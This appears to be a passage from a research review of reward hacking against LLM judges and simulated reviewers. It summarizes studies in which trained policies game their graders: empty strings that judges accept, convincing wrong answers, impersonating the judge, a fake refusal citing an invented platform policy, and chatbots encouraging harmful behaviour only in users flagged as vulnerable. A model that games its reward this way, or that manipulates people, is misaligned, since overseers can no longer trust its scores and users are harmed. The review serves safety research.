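Two of these runs closely resembled the worked example. The policy produced one pattern about 2.1% of the time and the other 0.4% to 0.6% of the time. The judge accepted the first pattern 61% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The more common pattern won in both runs, at steps 50 and 60. In two other runs, the policy produced the patterns at similar rates, and the one that the judge accepted three times as often won.

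Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 97.4% for exposure, 93.7% for the false-positive rate, and only 37.9% for the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers. That accuracy is at a disadvantage in this comparison, however, because it is the same for every pattern.

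The same account explains most of the puzzle left by Huang and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of those judges, the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the off-the-shelf judge accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf judge in one. That was the only run in which a pattern's exposure against the off-the-shelf judge was high enough.

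"High enough" here meant at least 1.92 rewards per step, the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the main runs. This threshold depends on the length of the runs, because the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. A pattern with lower exposure might have needed more than 300 steps to be exploited.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict which pattern the policy will exploit at the end of training. In four two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the lower false-positive rate. In three of those runs it later switched to the other pattern, 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit.

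GRPO rewards an answer relative to others in its group. Early on, pattern A is compared mostly with honest attempts, many of which the judge rejects. Once A makes up most of the group, the average acceptance rate approaches A's 61%. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time then has an advantage, if the policy still produces it occasionally. In the fourth run, that pattern had disappeared, so the policy kept using A.

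Fixing one flaw at a time may therefore achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the policy ended up exploiting. Blocking the pattern it had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited something else.

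### Where the patterns come from outside the laboratory

The main limitation of this study is its use of planted examples, which made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Three comparison runs without them showed no exploitation. The experiment shows which of several available exploits a policy takes up, but not how an exploit becomes available. It also used only one small policy, short training runs and patterns researchers already knew about.

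Ordinary training data can accidentally make an exploit easier for reinforcement learning to find. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with a test program that the models could rewrite. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat the test. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, which had cheated in 1.2% of them. After this, reinforcement learning raised two of these models' cheating rates to between 80% and 90%, but another's stayed near zero.

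They had kept only the solutions that passed the test, which is why the cheating ones remained. A developer who fine-tunes a policy on outputs that a simulated reviewer approved could make the same mistake.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors that nobody planted. Zhang trained small models to write programs, using about three tests per task as the reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed these tests but failed a much larger set. This count predicted where training would reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks.

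But the faulty programs didn't become more common among the rewarded ones over 400 training steps. A correct program and a faulty one that both pass the tests get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the faulty one. Even an error that is common and accepted may not become more frequent if honest work earns the same reward.

Training may find a simulated reviewer's error more easily when the error favors a feature that goes along with good work. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added an artificial preference to an LLM judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. The policy exploited the preference in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the two settings where exploitation started latest, the favored feature was less common in successful answers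 than in failed ones. In the three where it started earliest, the feature was about equally common in both.

The researchers think the policy didn't exploit the other two preferences because it so rarely produced the features they favoured. A plausible reason is that training on the real task had made the late features rarer before the bonus could take effect.

How often a policy exploits a judge before training is therefore not enough to predict when exploitation will take over. *SimHack* (2026) likewise found that a higher initial rate doesn't necessarily mean an earlier takeover, and that the same starting policy can behave very differently under different training recipes.

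### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on two sets of problems. The original policy had solved the hard ones in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets.

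The difference lies in how much each reward is worth. If a judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group and each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the group's average is q and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The GRPO formula then gives

advantage of an accepted answer = (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65. If it accepts six, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.58. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero, and Bay and Yearick (2026) write in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a unanimous group "teaches nothing". On a hard problem, most honest attempts fail, so an accepted exploit may be the only answer in its group that receives a reward.

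Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejected exploits count too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is

average advantage = (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

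The judge accepts pattern A 61% of the time. On hard problems with q = 0.20, the pattern's average advantage is about +1.0, so training makes it more common. On easy problems with q = 0.64, its average advantage is −0.06, so training makes it slightly rarer. The judge's flaw is the same in both cases, but on easy problems honest work receives a higher average reward than pattern A.

One of the runs with a blocked pattern shows this effect. Exposure favoured a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. The pattern therefore gained almost nothing from its rewards and never spread. Lyu and colleagues' predictions of which patterns the policy would exploit improved somewhat when they replaced exposure with a score based on average advantage.

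GRPO's division by the standard deviation is only part of the explanation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that this step gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted answer would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems. Their two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

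### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

How far a policy exploits its judge is a separate question from which exploit it finds first. One view is that this depends on the gap in ability between the two, so a judge becomes unsafe once the policy is as capable as it is. Another is that the judge's own quality matters most, whatever policy it grades.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to test these views against each other by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges from several model families, for a total of 12 pairings. The judges saw a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer.

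Wang measured a judge's quality by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one before training. The measure of depth was the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

At a depth of 0, the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before. At a depth of 1, it accepts all of them. The results for the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%, were as follows:

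| Judge | Quality | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
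| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pairing's accuracy rose more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Across the 12 pairings, judge quality and depth had a rank correlation of −0.69, so policies tended to exploit better judges less deeply. Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family. But size predicted depth poorly across families, since the depth for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

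Small policies might have failed to improve under any reward, so Wang also trained both on correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, which suggests that the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Its flat accuracy under the judges may reflect the short training run, though this doesn't explain the steep falls under the weakest judges.

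In the comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the speed of exploitation did not follow the size of the gap between policy and judge. One comparison set a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge against a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The first pair had the larger gap, so exploitation should have been slower there if a larger gap protected the judge. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner in the first pair than in the second.

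Even so, Wang's design can't show which of the two views is right. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's quality and the policy's initial accuracy, so with only two policies, the gap rose and fell with the judge's quality, apart from one fixed difference between the policies. The judge was smaller than the policy in only one pairing, and that judge came from another model family and solved problems about as well as the policy did.

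Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when a policy soon becomes clearly better than its judge. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Flash Lite. In their basic set-up, acceptance kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

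When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, the policy began exploiting it sooner. This also fits both views, because a weaker judge has lower quality and is further behind the policy in capability.

Judge quality seems to matter in Wang's experiment but not in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy was a poor predictor. This is probably because the exploits were different. Wang's policies won approval with fluent, ordinary wrong solutions. Of the 220 Wang examined, 127 went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in arithmetic. An accuracy test on ordinary answers contains many such mistakes, so it measures how well a judge catches them. But it contains almost no gibberish or empty assurances, so a judge can pass the test and still accept them.

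The judge also accepts many ordinary mistakes from the start of training. About three quarters of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's early training answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge initially accepted 26.5% of wrong answers. With 64 answers per step, the judge would have accepted roughly 13 wrong answers in each early step.

A better judge reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges, one that agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. The policy exploited the second judge less, but throughout training it still earned credit that the panel would not have given.

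### A judge fitted to one person

None of these studies used a judge fitted to one person's verdicts, so applying their results to such a judge requires inference. The main inference is that a simulated reviewer's rare blind spots matter only if the policy encounters them.

In the earlier example, one output in a thousand is of a kind that always wins undeserved approval. With 256 outputs per step, this flaw's exposure is about 0.26, far below the 1.92 at which Lyu and colleagues began to see exploitation. In a short run like theirs, it would probably do no harm. With ten times as many outputs per step, its exposure would be 2.6, and the policy might well find it.

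A smaller error on a common kind of output would be more urgent. Suppose a fifth of the policy's outputs are wrong but sound confident, and the simulated reviewer approves 30% of these, compared with 20% of outputs overall. These outputs have an exposure of about 15, and training would reinforce them from the start because their approval rate is above average. A developer with limited access to the expert should therefore worry first about what the policy already writes often.

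One way to check is to sample outputs from the starting policy and have the expert review the ones the simulated reviewer approves. The sample has to be fairly large. If 300 random outputs contain no wrongly approved ones, the true rate could still be about 1%, which means an exposure of 2.6 at 256 outputs per step. Ruling out an exposure of 1.92 with 95% confidence would take about 400 outputs with no wrong approvals.

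The developer would also need to repeat the check during training, because a policy that has found one exploit produces different outputs and may then find another. Because the check compares predictions with the expert's verdicts, it can reveal only prediction errors, not mistakes that the expert also makes.

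## Do the exploits work only on the reviewer they were found on?

Some exploits work only on that reviewer, but many also work on other evaluators. When a policy learns to win approval with fluent wrong answers, judges that weren't used in its training often accept more of those answers too.

### Telling three kinds of exploit apart

A simulation-only exploit gets approval from the simulated reviewer, but the real reviewer would reject it. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gave high scores to garbled summaries that people immediately disliked.

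A personal exploit works on the real reviewer because of that reviewer's habits, and most other people would reject it. Suppose an expert approves nearly any argument that cites a favorite textbook. An accurate simulation of this expert would reproduce the habit, and the policy would learn to cite the textbook.

A shared exploit relies on a weakness that most evaluators have. For example, a long calculation with one wrong sum near the end may get past the simulation, the reviewer and the reviewer's colleagues.

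To find out which kind a policy has learned, developers can save its outputs from before and after training and have several evaluators score both sets:

| What the policy learned | Simulated reviewer's approval | Real reviewer's approval | Other evaluators' approval | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only exploit | Rises | Flat | Usually flat | Flat |
| Personal exploit | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat |
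| Shared exploit | Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat |
| Real improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Only the last column separates a shared exploit from a real improvement, so on tasks without a truth check the two look the same.

Whether an exploit counts as shared also depends on which other evaluators are chosen. If the reviewer is a person and the other evaluators are all language models, an exploit might work on every model and still fail on the person.

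Evaluators also differ in strictness, which makes raw changes hard to compare. Suppose a strict judge's false-positive rate rises from 10% to 30% and a lenient judge's from 70% to 77%. The first rise is nearly three times as large, but the lenient judge's rate had much less room to rise. Wang measured depth as the rise divided by the largest possible rise, which gives 0.22 for the strict judge and 0.23 for the lenient one.

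### Wrong answers that other judges accept

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this kind of test on school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. It then trained on pairs of these answers, learning to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model judged from a prompt, and nobody had trained it to predict a person's verdicts.

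After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on new problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between the two didn't widen when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused it to widen.

Zhou then had other judges score the same answers. The table gives the results of one training run, with depth calculated from Zhou's figures:

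| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.17 |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.20 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, including the two from other model families. The wrong answers that the training judge accepted had become shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic, so the policy hadn't just learned to pad its answers or add a phrase that fools the judge.

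After training, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, only 11 percentage points more than the 44% it accepted before. But this was the mildest of three runs, and the average across them rose from 44% to 65%. Even in the mildest run, the panel's approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right, because it accepted about 64% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones.

The judges' mistakes overlapped from the start. Before training, the three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% if their mistakes had been unrelated. After training, they unanimously accepted 55%, compared with 47% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Most of the panel's deterioration therefore came from each judge getting worse separately. Some of the change was abrupt, though, since 117 of the 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted after training replaced answers that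 none of them had accepted.

In a second set of runs, Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts five times, and it exploited the judge in three of them. A Qwen judge scored answers from two of the runs with exploitation and one without. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% for the two runs with exploitation and stayed roughly flat for the one without. This makes it unlikely that other judges become more lenient toward any policy that has trained for a while.

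The setting favored exploitation. Zhou held accuracy down by turning off the policy's reasoning and asking for a short structured answer. If every right answer passes, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is small for a policy that is usually right. When Zhou let the policy reason at length, its starting accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88 and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The large gaps come from policies that get most of their problems wrong.

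### Why adding judges doesn't remove a shared weakness

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. Zhou explains its failure with a model in which every wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, s, and every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. At any given plausibility, the judges decide independently. If judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s with probability qᵢ(s), a panel of three that must be unanimous has

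panel's false-positive rate = average over wrong answers of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)

This is never lower than the product of the three judges' separate false-positive rates, and it is usually higher because the judges tend to accept the same answers.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are crude and half are polished. Each of three judges accepts 20% of the crude ones and 90% of the polished ones, or 55% overall. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 17% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated only within each type, all three accept 0.8% of the crude answers and 73% of the polished ones, which averages 37%.

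Now suppose training makes every wrong answer polished. The unanimous panel accepts 73% of them, twice as many as before. A majority panel accepts 97%, which is worse than a single judge, who accepts 90%.

The same problem affects any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. As each judge's chance of accepting the most plausible wrong answers approaches 100%, so does the panel's. Requiring ten judges to agree would cut the panel's rate in this example to 35%, but it would also reject more right answers. Further training could also push each judge's rate above 90%. To avoid the problem, at least one judge has to reject answers for some reason other than how plausible they look, for example by working out its own answer first.

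Real judges don't all respond to exactly the same signal. If they did, Llama's false-positive rate would probably have risen more than it did. Judges also differ in how strict they are. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on 100 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 answers and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected 13.

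The two judges may make a poor panel despite their opposite errors, because the strict judge and the lenient one may respond to the same signal with different thresholds. In that case, the strict judge would delay the exploit, since the policy would have to produce more convincing answers, but wouldn't prevent it. QUBRIC's comparison can't show whether this is the case, because the researchers didn't train a policy to exploit these judges and re-score its outputs.

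In Zhou's experiment, using the panel as the reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. A policy that has to satisfy three judges gets no reward for an exploit that works on only one of them, so training selects for exploits that carry over between judges. However, the Qwen judge came from the same family as one panel member, which probably helped the exploits carry over to it.

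### Exploits that barely carry over

Wang's experiment with small policies and separate judges gave weaker results. Wang took wrong answers that had got past Qwen judges in training and had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge score them:

| Judge used in training | Depth when Llama scored the same answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | 0.07 to 0.36 |

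A negative depth means that Llama accepted these answers less often than it accepted the policy's ordinary wrong answers from before training. So the exploits found against the weakest Qwen judge hardly worked on Llama, although they worked almost every time on that judge. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the automatic check misread some correct answers as wrong, so its figures may be too high.

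The two studies agree more than you would think from their summaries. Zhou's Llama judge had a depth of 0.17, within the range Wang found for the stronger training judges. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wang re-scored only answers that had already got past the training judge, while Zhou re-scored all the wrong ones. But in both studies, exploits found against Qwen judges only partly carried over to Llama, and Zhou's stronger results came from Gemma and other Qwen models.

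The transfer may be near zero because a very weak judge stops rejecting answers. Wang's smallest Qwen judge ended up accepting every answer from the smaller policy, so a convincing mistake earned no more reward than a clumsy one. A better judge still rejects clumsy mistakes, so the wrong answers it accepts are more likely to convince other reviewers. Wang's count of error types doesn't settle this. Arithmetic slips caused 9 to 12 of every 40 errors under all three Qwen judges, so the weakest judge's exploits didn't depend on unusually simple slips.

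Exploits that use empty answers can be even more specific to one judge. Lyu and colleagues tried their short strings on a newer judge, a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. The judges that policies exploited had accepted some patterns on most problems. The researchers expected such answers to earn fewer than 0.17 rewards per training step from the newer judge, so they didn't train against it.

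### A simulation that learned the reviewer's reasoning

These judges weren't predicting anyone's verdicts, so their results can't show whether an exploit that works on a simulated reviewer also works on the real one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a gold judge in place of the real reviewer.

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which gave answers to general requests a score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its grades to train much smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these simulated reviewers learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to write out the gold judge's reasoning before scoring, and were then trained further with a reward for coming close to its score. The researchers trained three small policies against the simulated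 reviewers for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' answers.

Training against simulated reviewers that didn't reason led to ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually got the full 9 points from the simulated reviewer, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger simulated reviewer raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but neither that nor a KL penalty prevented it.

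When the AI was trained against the simulated reviewers that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Judged by those scores alone, the training would count as a success.

When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful, the best-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused. It claimed that a platform policy forbade the task, added a line marking the end of the response, and followed it with an assessment praising the refusal as correct. It ended with a made-up policy prohibiting exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found this strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

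The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because similar ones had appeared in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with baseline answers, the Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it won only 39%, against 56% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a simulated reviewer that compared pairs of answers won 91% in creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. Its outputs included made-up task requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as the user's own.

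The two Qwen policies in the main experiment did not reach the Llama policy's level, so the starting model matters too. No person graded these outputs either. Someone who had asked for an essay would presumably notice that there wasn't one. If so, the exploit works across language models but would fail on nearly any human reviewer.

### Does a more faithful simulation move the exploit to the reviewer?

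The natural explanation for this result is that a crude simulation has flaws of its own, which the policy exploits first. A more faithful simulation has fewer such flaws, so the policy keeps searching until it finds a flaw in the reviewer.

If "faithful" means high agreement on a fixed test, the results contradict this reading:

| Simulated reviewer | Agreement with the gold judge | How the gold judge scored the trained policies |
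|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Marked down |
| 14B, scores immediately, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Marked down |
| 4B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Marked down |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Marked down |
| 8B, learned brief reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Marked down |
| 8B, learned medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but short of the best |
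| 4B, learned full reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, learned full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Very high |

The simulated reviewer with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more than the small one that had learned the gold judge's full reasoning, but only the small one produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Three simulated reviewers with agreement of about 86, where 100 is perfect, led to three different outcomes.

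The fixed test contained ordinary answers, however, and the policies ended up writing very unusual ones. Simulated reviewers that scored immediately gave close to 9 points to the policies trained against them, while the gold judge gave those policies far fewer. When the simulated reviewers had learned the full reasoning, both they and the gold judge gave close to 9 points. These reviewers therefore matched the gold judge more closely on the policies' unusual answers, which the fixed test couldn't show.

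Part of this result is guaranteed, because if the predictions are right, outputs with high predicted scores must also get high scores from the reviewer. The experiment also showed that the policy got those scores by exploiting the gold judge rather than by writing better answers. This is presumably because an 8-billion-parameter model can improve its essays only so far, and the fake refusal scored higher.

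The reading therefore holds more narrowly, for simulations that copy how the reviewer reasons. Such a simulation can stay accurate on strange outputs, and an AI trained against it may then learn to exploit the reviewer's own weaknesses. The same could be true of Ye and Benton's grader, which learned from an expert's full critiques.

Training against a crude simulation also led the policy to exploit it, and the policy's outputs didn't satisfy the gold judge either, so these results aren't a reason for developers to prefer crude simulations. But an exploit that the reviewer rejects is easier to notice.

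### Gains that hold up under outside judges

Training against a simulated reviewer seems to have gone well in *How2Everything*. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday and technical tasks. Their simulated reviewer was an 8-billion-parameter model fitted to about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts on whether a set of instructions contained a mistake serious enough to prevent success. It agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

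After 1,000 training steps, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same outputs. The figures show how many percentage points more of the instructions each judge passed than before training:

| Policy | Simulated reviewer | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | +13.2 | +9.2 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3, 8B | +10.1 | +8.8 | +8.0 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | +10.6 | +11.1 | +6.8 |

The simulated reviewer imitates GPT-5, so the GPT-5 column shows how much of the gain the simulated reviewer predicted correctly. For the smaller Qwen model, about 30% of the gain disappeared under GPT-5, which looks like a mild exploit that works only on the simulated reviewer. Gemini had no role in the training, and 64% to 80% of the gain remained when it was the reviewer.

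The part that remained could be a real improvement or an exploit that works on more than one judge. Liu and colleagues' policy also did well with an outside judge, and the reason became clear only from reading its outputs. Chang and colleagues validated their judges by having people check the verdicts on 200 sets of instructions, but they used only models for the comparison before and after training.

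The study's design makes real improvement the more likely explanation. For every task, the simulated reviewer saw a reference set of instructions from a web page and could check the policy's steps against it. The researchers also rewarded the policy separately for staying close to the reference's length. Without that reward, the two Qwen policies wrote 34% and 53% more than the reference, and their scores rose by 24 and 28 points instead of 13 and 10. Chang and colleagues attribute these larger gains to length, because their tests had shown that wordier instructions scored better even without new content.

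The training also involved far fewer outputs. With four tasks per batch and eight attempts at each, 1,000 steps produce about 32,000 outputs. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment had produced at least 700,000 before the gold judge's scores rose sharply. *How2Everything* shows that moderate training can produce gains that outside judges confirm, but it doesn't rule out that the same policies would have found an exploit with more training.

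### Exploits aimed at particular people

A policy may also learn several exploits and use each one only on the people it works on. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this by repeatedly training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a language model playing the user.

In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while others gave better ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw a short description of each user that implied either that the person was gullible and overdependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions.

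Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. At that rate, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no susceptible user, and the problem would barely change the average rating. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

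This was possible because the reward depended on who the user was and the chatbot had information about who that was. A reward model that gives an answer the same score whoever reads it creates no incentive to treat users differently, but simulations of individual people create one if the policy can tell whose simulation will grade it.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three settings, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. They used a separate LLM judge to measure how much more harmful a model's answers to susceptible users became. The judge's ratings of 150 answers agreed with those of three human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

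In the therapy setting, larger models targeted susceptible users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting). Larger models targeted susceptible users more when users asked a general chatbot for advice about risky behavior (0.81) or for its views on politics (0.72). The therapy prompt described the user's vulnerability openly, while in the other two settings a model had to infer it from how the user wrote.

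Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find the cause. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from targeting users more than smaller ones did. The results came close to those of the therapy setting only after the researchers also added explicit descriptions of vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models thus seem better both at responding carefully to an explicit warning and at exploiting a subtle hint. Size alone gives no protection, since two large models without safety training still targeted susceptible users heavily in the therapy setting.

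The amount of targeting before training poorly predicted the amount afterward. Three of the Qwen models showed none at the start, but one of them later showed more than the smallest models.

The researchers created these simulated users by describing types of user in prompts, without using any real person's verdicts. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a second language model's ratings agreed poorly with those of the model that supplied the reward. An exploit that works on one model's simulation of a user might therefore fail on another model's simulation of the same user.

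### Simulations of two different people

None of these studies trained a policy against a simulation of one named person and then scored its outputs with a simulation of another, so their results don't show how often an exploit works only on the reviewer it was found on. Other studies may have run this test.

The test would be hard to interpret without also trying the exploit on the two people themselves. Suppose a developer simulates Anna and Ben by putting each person's past verdicts into the same language model's prompt, then trains a policy against Anna's simulation. If the policy finds an exploit that also works on Ben's simulation, Anna and Ben may share a weakness, or the weakness may come from the language model that both simulations use. In He and colleagues' PersonaJudge experiment, using the right person's examples instead of someone else's improved accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage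 points, so two such simulations may be much more alike than the people are.

If the exploit fails on Ben's simulation, the result is more informative, because something about Anna's examples must have made the difference. Anna's own verdicts on the outputs would then show whether the exploit relied on a habit of hers or on a mistake in her simulation.

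## How does this pressure differ from direct human feedback?

Most training that developers describe as learning from human feedback already uses a simulated reviewer. A simulated reviewer supplies far more verdicts than a person who judges every output and applies a steadier standard, but it adds its own mistakes to the person's. Direct feedback would remove only those added mistakes, because people can still reward outputs that merely look good, especially when they see only part of what the AI did.

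### Why developers rarely train on people's verdicts directly

With purely direct feedback, a person would judge each output and the training algorithm would use that verdict as the reward. Some early systems came close, learning only while a human trainer was giving feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, thought this would take far too much human time for policies that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained the policy on the reward model's predictions.

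OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons between video clips. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy practiced for about 70 simulated hours. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, so the person saw at most an hour of footage, and only the reward model graded the rest.

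Language models are trained in much the same way. Wen and colleagues note that most RLHF pipelines use an automatic stand-in for human ratings, because asking people during training costs too much. Their own human study allowed ten minutes for judging a program and took 150 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the roughly 100,000 grades that Ye and Benton's experiments needed would take a person almost 17,000 hours.

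People's verdicts also affect models more directly in other ways. A company may release whichever of two finished models people prefer. Users' thumbs-up ratings are also close to direct feedback, and they contributed to the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But a company that trains on such ratings usually fits a reward model to them first.

### Five points of comparison

| | Simulated reviewer | Person judging each output | Basis |
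|---|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | Often 100,000 or more | Hundreds or thousands | Evidence |
| Consistency | High, unless it samples its reasoning | Varies between people and occasions | Evidence that people vary, argument about the effect on training |
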